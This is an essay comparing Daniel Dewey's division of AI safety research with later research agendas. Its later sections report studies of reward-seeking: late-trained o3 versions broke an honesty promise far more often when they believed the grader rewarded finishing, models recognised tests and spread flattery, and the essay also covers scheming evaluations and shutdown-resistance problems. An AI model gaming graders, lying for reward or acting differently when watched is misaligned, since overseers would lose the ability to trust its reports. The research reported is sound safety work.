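Dewey's assessment of one grantee, MIRI, shows more exactly how he weighed research. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he considered MIRI's attempt to find a complete mathematical account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. As he understood it, MIRI argued that small design mistakes in a very capable system could be catastrophic, and that people who lack a basic theory of what they are building will make many mistakes.

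He gave this theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it matured while little other alignment research took place. But he expected other research to take place and thought it might leave the theory little to add, so he halved the figure to about 10%. Instead, he favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a terrible decision only through a whole series of human-endorsed steps.

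Dewey knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete description of this kind to design or repair a real AI system, and few AI researchers had taken up the work. The funder had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviewers saw little potential in the papers for reducing risk. Dewey considered whether the poor reception was only because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He thought this explained why philosophers had neglected MIRI's decision theory, which he considered good work. He doubted that it fully explained the response to the AI papers, because the reviewers had described them accurately and found some impressive.

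Even at 10%, Dewey wanted the work to continue, because MIRI had been early and perceptive about the risks and few others would fund this research if Open Philanthropy did not. But the work did little to bring AI researchers into the field, and he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from bringing them in. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

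Nate Soares of MIRI replied that a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work, or one whose misalignment was obvious. The theory was meant to help developers who had reached that point and couldn't see how to fix the problem. Wei Dai objected that the alternative, which owed much to the researcher Paul Christiano, might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same difficulties. Dai's point is a fair objection to the halving from 20% to 10%, which depends on how well a young, little-tested approach would turn out.

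Dai also pointed out that the four technical advisers on the MIRI grant all had a machine learning background or favoured machine learning approaches, and that two of them worked at OpenAI, which the funder also supported. In another discussion, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted the argument that MIRI deserved support because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. Dewey partly agreed, because he wanted enough of the work to continue that people would find out if he was wrong. The dispute continued after he left the funder. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still counted the approach among the most controversial in AI safety.

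Dewey reasons here about the chance of success, the supply of researchers and what other funders would do, and does not use the guide's three areas. When he mentions the wider choice, he again divides it in two, contrasting technical research with "strategy, policy, and outreach".

### Writing for newcomers again

After leaving his post, Dewey returned to the kind of work he had done in 2015. In May 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $175,000 for him to summarize existing alignment research and investigate promising projects, to show junior researchers and others how to contribute. It recommended another $175,000 in *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022*, for a website explaining how AI poses a global risk and for proposals for safety experiments. These are the only known grants with a purpose similar to the guide's. They show that the funder valued introductions to the field, and Dewey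 as a writer of them, but neither grant description mentions the guide or its three areas.

Berger and Oehlsen later gave the funder's own account of its early years in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They recall that in 2015 there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome, and that nobody knew, for instance, whether tighter regulation would reduce the risk or increase it. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists, and it deliberately supported people who disagreed with each other. They add that the 10% estimate for 2036 felt very bold in 2016, and that some of the funder's early views now look accurate or even conservative.

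By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen were sorting the funder's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Capacity means field building, and safeguards combine technical methods with policy. Visibility covers forecasts of AI progress and tests of what new systems can do, including whether they scheme against their developers. Much of this is technical foresight, which regained its own place once there were powerful systems to test. Berger and Oehlsen justify this work by pointing out that AI companies cannot fully predict what their products will be able to do.

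## How does the division compare with later research agendas?

Researchers have divided the work on AI risk by engineering problem, by cause of harm and by political scenario. None of the best-known agendas sorts research, as Dewey does, by the question it ultimately tries to answer, and no source shows that his guide influenced any of them. Other researchers also treated some of his areas as single units, but broke up others.

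### Two agendas Dewey already knew

Dewey knew two of these agendas when he wrote the guide, because he had co-written one, which cites the other. In the older one, MIRI's technical agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide the building of a safe superintelligent machine into three challenges. Its designers must make it reliably pursue its goals, give it goals that are good for people, and ensure that it lets them correct it, since early versions will contain mistakes. One small problem Soares and Fallenstein pose is to design preferences that make a machine shut down when somebody presses a button, but give it no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone from pressing it.

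All of this is system design. Foresight appears mainly in a premise about convergent instrumental goals and in a 2002 experiment showing that a search program can use its hardware in unexpected ways. The program, set up to produce an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

The agenda has no section on strategy, but Soares and Fallenstein used strategic reasoning to decide what to include. They chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with safe systems in particular. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. For example, a machine with reasons to manipulate its programmers is poorly suited to research on removing those reasons. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because many people already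 worked on it.

Russell and colleagues, by contrast, put verification first. They divide research into short-term and long-term priorities, and group the long-term ones under verification, validity, security and control. Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows the difference between the first two. Its owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Verification could prove that the robot meets its specification, while validity research addresses the mistake in the specification itself. Security keeps outsiders from tampering with the robot, and control lets people stop or repair it once it is running.

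The joint article puts law, ethics, economics and policy in its short-term half, and its long-term half is entirely technical. Questions that Dewey would soon call foresight are scattered through the long-term pages on control, such as when acquiring resources is a machine's best strategy and whether simple experimental systems would do it. Forecasting superintelligence comes last. Later that year, writing alone, Dewey made foresight and strategy separate areas. The difference in audience may explain this. The joint article was the basis for an open letter to a profession, and it reports that an expert panel from that profession had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

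### The engineers' agendas

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published eight months after the guide, restrict themselves to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They sort five problems by where each one originates:

- The objective is wrong, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what people wanted.
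- The objective is right but too expensive to check often, so people can supervise only a little of what the system does.
- The learning process goes wrong, because the system does damage while exploring or meets situations unlike its training.

The vacuum cleaner is an example of reward hacking. All five problems fall within system design and split it more finely than Dewey did. Strategy is absent, and foresight appears only in a final discussion of how to think about more advanced systems. The advantage of this narrow scope was that a machine learning researcher could start on any of the five without holding a view about superintelligence.

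DeepMind's safety team proposed a simpler scheme in 2018: specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means making the system's objective match what people want, and it covers the vacuum cleaner example. Robustness means that the system keeps working safely when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Assurance means being able to monitor a running system and intervene. Assurance is hard to place in Dewey's division, because monitoring a machine is a way of both finding out what it is like and keeping it safe.

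By 2025, Google DeepMind was dividing the field by the cause of harm. In its technical safety approach, it distinguishes misuse, in which a person intends the harm; misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, in which nobody intends the harm; and structural risks, which arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The vacuum cleaner would count as misaligned only if it knew its owner objected to the trick; otherwise, its behavior would count as a mistake. The approach focuses on technical answers to misalignment and to misuse, which Dewey had excluded, and leaves most of strategy to others.

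### A separate agenda for governance

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at FHI, published a separate agenda for strategy in 2018. He defined the AI governance problem as devising the norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI, and divided it into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. AI politics concerns how governments, companies and other groups are likely to behave, and ideal governance concerns what arrangements people should want, so together they split Dewey's strategy area into descriptive and normative parts. The technical landscape covers what advanced systems could do, when they might arrive and how hard they would be to make safe. This is largely Dewey's technical foresight, although Dafoe's programme was for social scientists. Dafoe also included unemployment, inequality and totalitarian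 rule, which go well beyond the control problem.

No document records a decision to separate the technical and governance agendas. The most likely reason for the separation is that they were meant to recruit different people. Machine learning researchers could test a cautious learning algorithm in a month and publish the result in their usual journals and conferences. Political scientists had to be approached differently, and Dafoe complained that scholars were neglecting AI while leaders of governments and firms were asking for advice. Funding was divided in a similar way, as Open Philanthropy's separate plans for misalignment and strategic risks show. The separation made it easier to begin work on each agenda, but it weakened the link between system design and strategy that Dewey had emphasized. None of the technical agendas works back from a strategy to the systems it would require.

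MIRI's governance agenda of 2025 does begin with strategy. It attaches research questions to four scenarios:

- Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development together, and then halt it.
- The United States runs a national project to develop advanced AI and control it.
- Governments regulate lightly and leave development mostly to companies.
- Countries deter each other's projects by threatening sabotage.

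MIRI argues for the coordinated halt. The first two scenarios resemble two strategies in Dewey's 2015 chapter, international coordination and an AI-empowered project. Light regulation has no counterpart there because Dewey was listing ways to end the period of risk, and light regulation would not end it. MIRI's agenda, which had previously left out strategy, became mostly about strategy after its leaders concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This change reflects the kind of dependence between design and strategy that Dewey described.

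| Agenda | What it divides | Principle | Dewey's areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | The task of building a safe agent | Design challenge | Splits system design; foresight is a premise; omits strategy |
| Russell and colleagues (2015) | Research on beneficial AI | Time horizon, then discipline or type of failure | Long-term half covers system design and some foresight; policy is short-term |
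| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Accidents in machine learning | Where the problem originates | Splits system design; omits strategy |
| DeepMind (2018) | Technical safety | What a safe system needs | Covers system design; assurance overlaps with foresight |
| Dafoe (2018) | AI governance | Technical facts, political behaviour, ideals | Splits strategy; includes much of foresight |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Risks from very capable AI | Cause of the harm | Covers system design; adds misuse; mostly omits strategy |
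| MIRI (2025) | Responses to advanced AI | Political scenario | Covers strategy; says little about system design |

### Where foresight went

Later research agendas split up technical foresight more than either of Dewey's other areas. One part became forecasting, which concerns when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how fast they will improve after that. Dafoe made forecasting a foundation for governance research. Google DeepMind's approach includes some forecasts as stated assumptions, for instance that AI ability will not stop at the human level.

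Another part of foresight research became testing. In 2015 nobody had a system general enough to reveal much about superintelligence, so foresight had to rely on argument. Developers now test new models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide on precautions. These tests give much firmer evidence than argument does, but only about the models tested, and Dewey was asking about machines that do not exist yet.

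Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming (covertly working against their developers), has changed its priorities because of this gap. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* moved such tests to second place because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Its staff now mainly study how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape behaviour. They want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. These are questions of technical foresight in nearly Dewey's sense, and researchers can now collect data on them.

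### An experiment on reward-seeking

One study of this kind, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examines models that try to earn high marks from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves just like one that pursues its developers' goals. The researchers found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes.

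Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. Neither style is better, so if the code follows whatever the grader supposedly likes, the model is favouring the grader over the users. The documents had to describe two opposed preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference attributed it to the others too. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party each time on short programming tasks.

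They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader more on average. Comparisons that didn't include the grader, such as users against company leaders, changed little. The most striking result comes from a task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest.

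| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In his 2011 work, Dewey assumed that an agent trained by reinforcement learning aims at reward. Højmark and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, since a model can earn high rewards without having any concept of reward, and they measured an increase in how much the model aimed at reward.

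It is uncertain how far the finding generalizes. The tests mostly covered programming, and the strength of the trend varied between them. In vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a participant in a training course reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. One small replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that this kind of training does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

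The study is technical foresight by Dewey's principle, because it shows a property that continued training can produce. But its measurement is also meant to help find remedies, which is system design.

### A theory of which traits spread

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a more general account of how training changes behaviour. They introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that breaks the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures behind it. They tested the framework on real models and hope such measurements will help settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

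An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to work out when training favours reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier, plausibly because a trick that works in only one kind of task is useful less often as the variety grows, while working out what the grader will reward can help in every task. In the model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if training was diverse enough to make up for it.

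A separate theory shows the kind of mathematics involved. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation that biologists already use for natural selection, the Price equation:

change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* × Δ*s*]

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer. The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. The last term is the average effect of changes in the trait score. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a training step doesn't change how flattering a given answer is.

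Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that one step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%, whether or not anybody meant to reward it. If only 1% of answers had been flattering, the same factor of 1.2 would have added just 0.2 percentage points, which is why rare traits spread slowly at first.

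Soubki and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When at least half the training hints were right, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test, and the equation closely matched the change.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues is also technical foresight, since it is meant to explain why some traits become more common during training, but its stated purpose is to find interventions that address the root cause of misaligned traits. Developers have already used similar mathematics for foresight while building a product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasting, from an early version of a model, which behaviours reinforcement learning would strengthen. The developers combined how common a behaviour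 already was with how much the reward favoured it, and compared the forecasts with outcomes over 318 training runs.

### Do the categories still hold?

These cases support the objection that testing models and studying their internal workings (interpretability) serve both foresight and design, which Dewey's division separates. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's research on its own models. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. This serves foresight because it shows what the model is like. In Claude Fable 5, researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This serves design because finding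 the representation allowed researchers to adjust it. A regulator could also use these findings to decide which models need outside inspection, which would be strategy.

Using the same tools in different areas doesn't refute Dewey's division, because he sorted work by its question, not its method. For example, researchers who test successive versions of o3 to learn whether more reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers are doing foresight, but if they run the same test to choose between two training recipes, they are doing system design.

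The reply works less well when one project has both aims, as the two 2026 studies do. The label then depends on which aim the researchers consider ultimate, and they may not have decided. In his summary, Dewey recommends the division partly to help with planning, but a funder can't easily pay for the foresight in such a project without also paying for the design. Strategy has remained more clearly separate, largely because it requires different skills.

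But the difference between the two uses has a practical consequence that a division by method would leave out. Once developers train a model to pass a test, the test is no longer good evidence about that model. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeker for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders want in that situation, so that it scores well without changing its aims. Models can also recognize tests. When a grader's taste conflicted with a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as an evaluation and submitted the code the user would like. Developers who want to know what their next model will be like therefore need to keep some tests out of training, even if the same team also uses tests, with the same tools, to improve the model.
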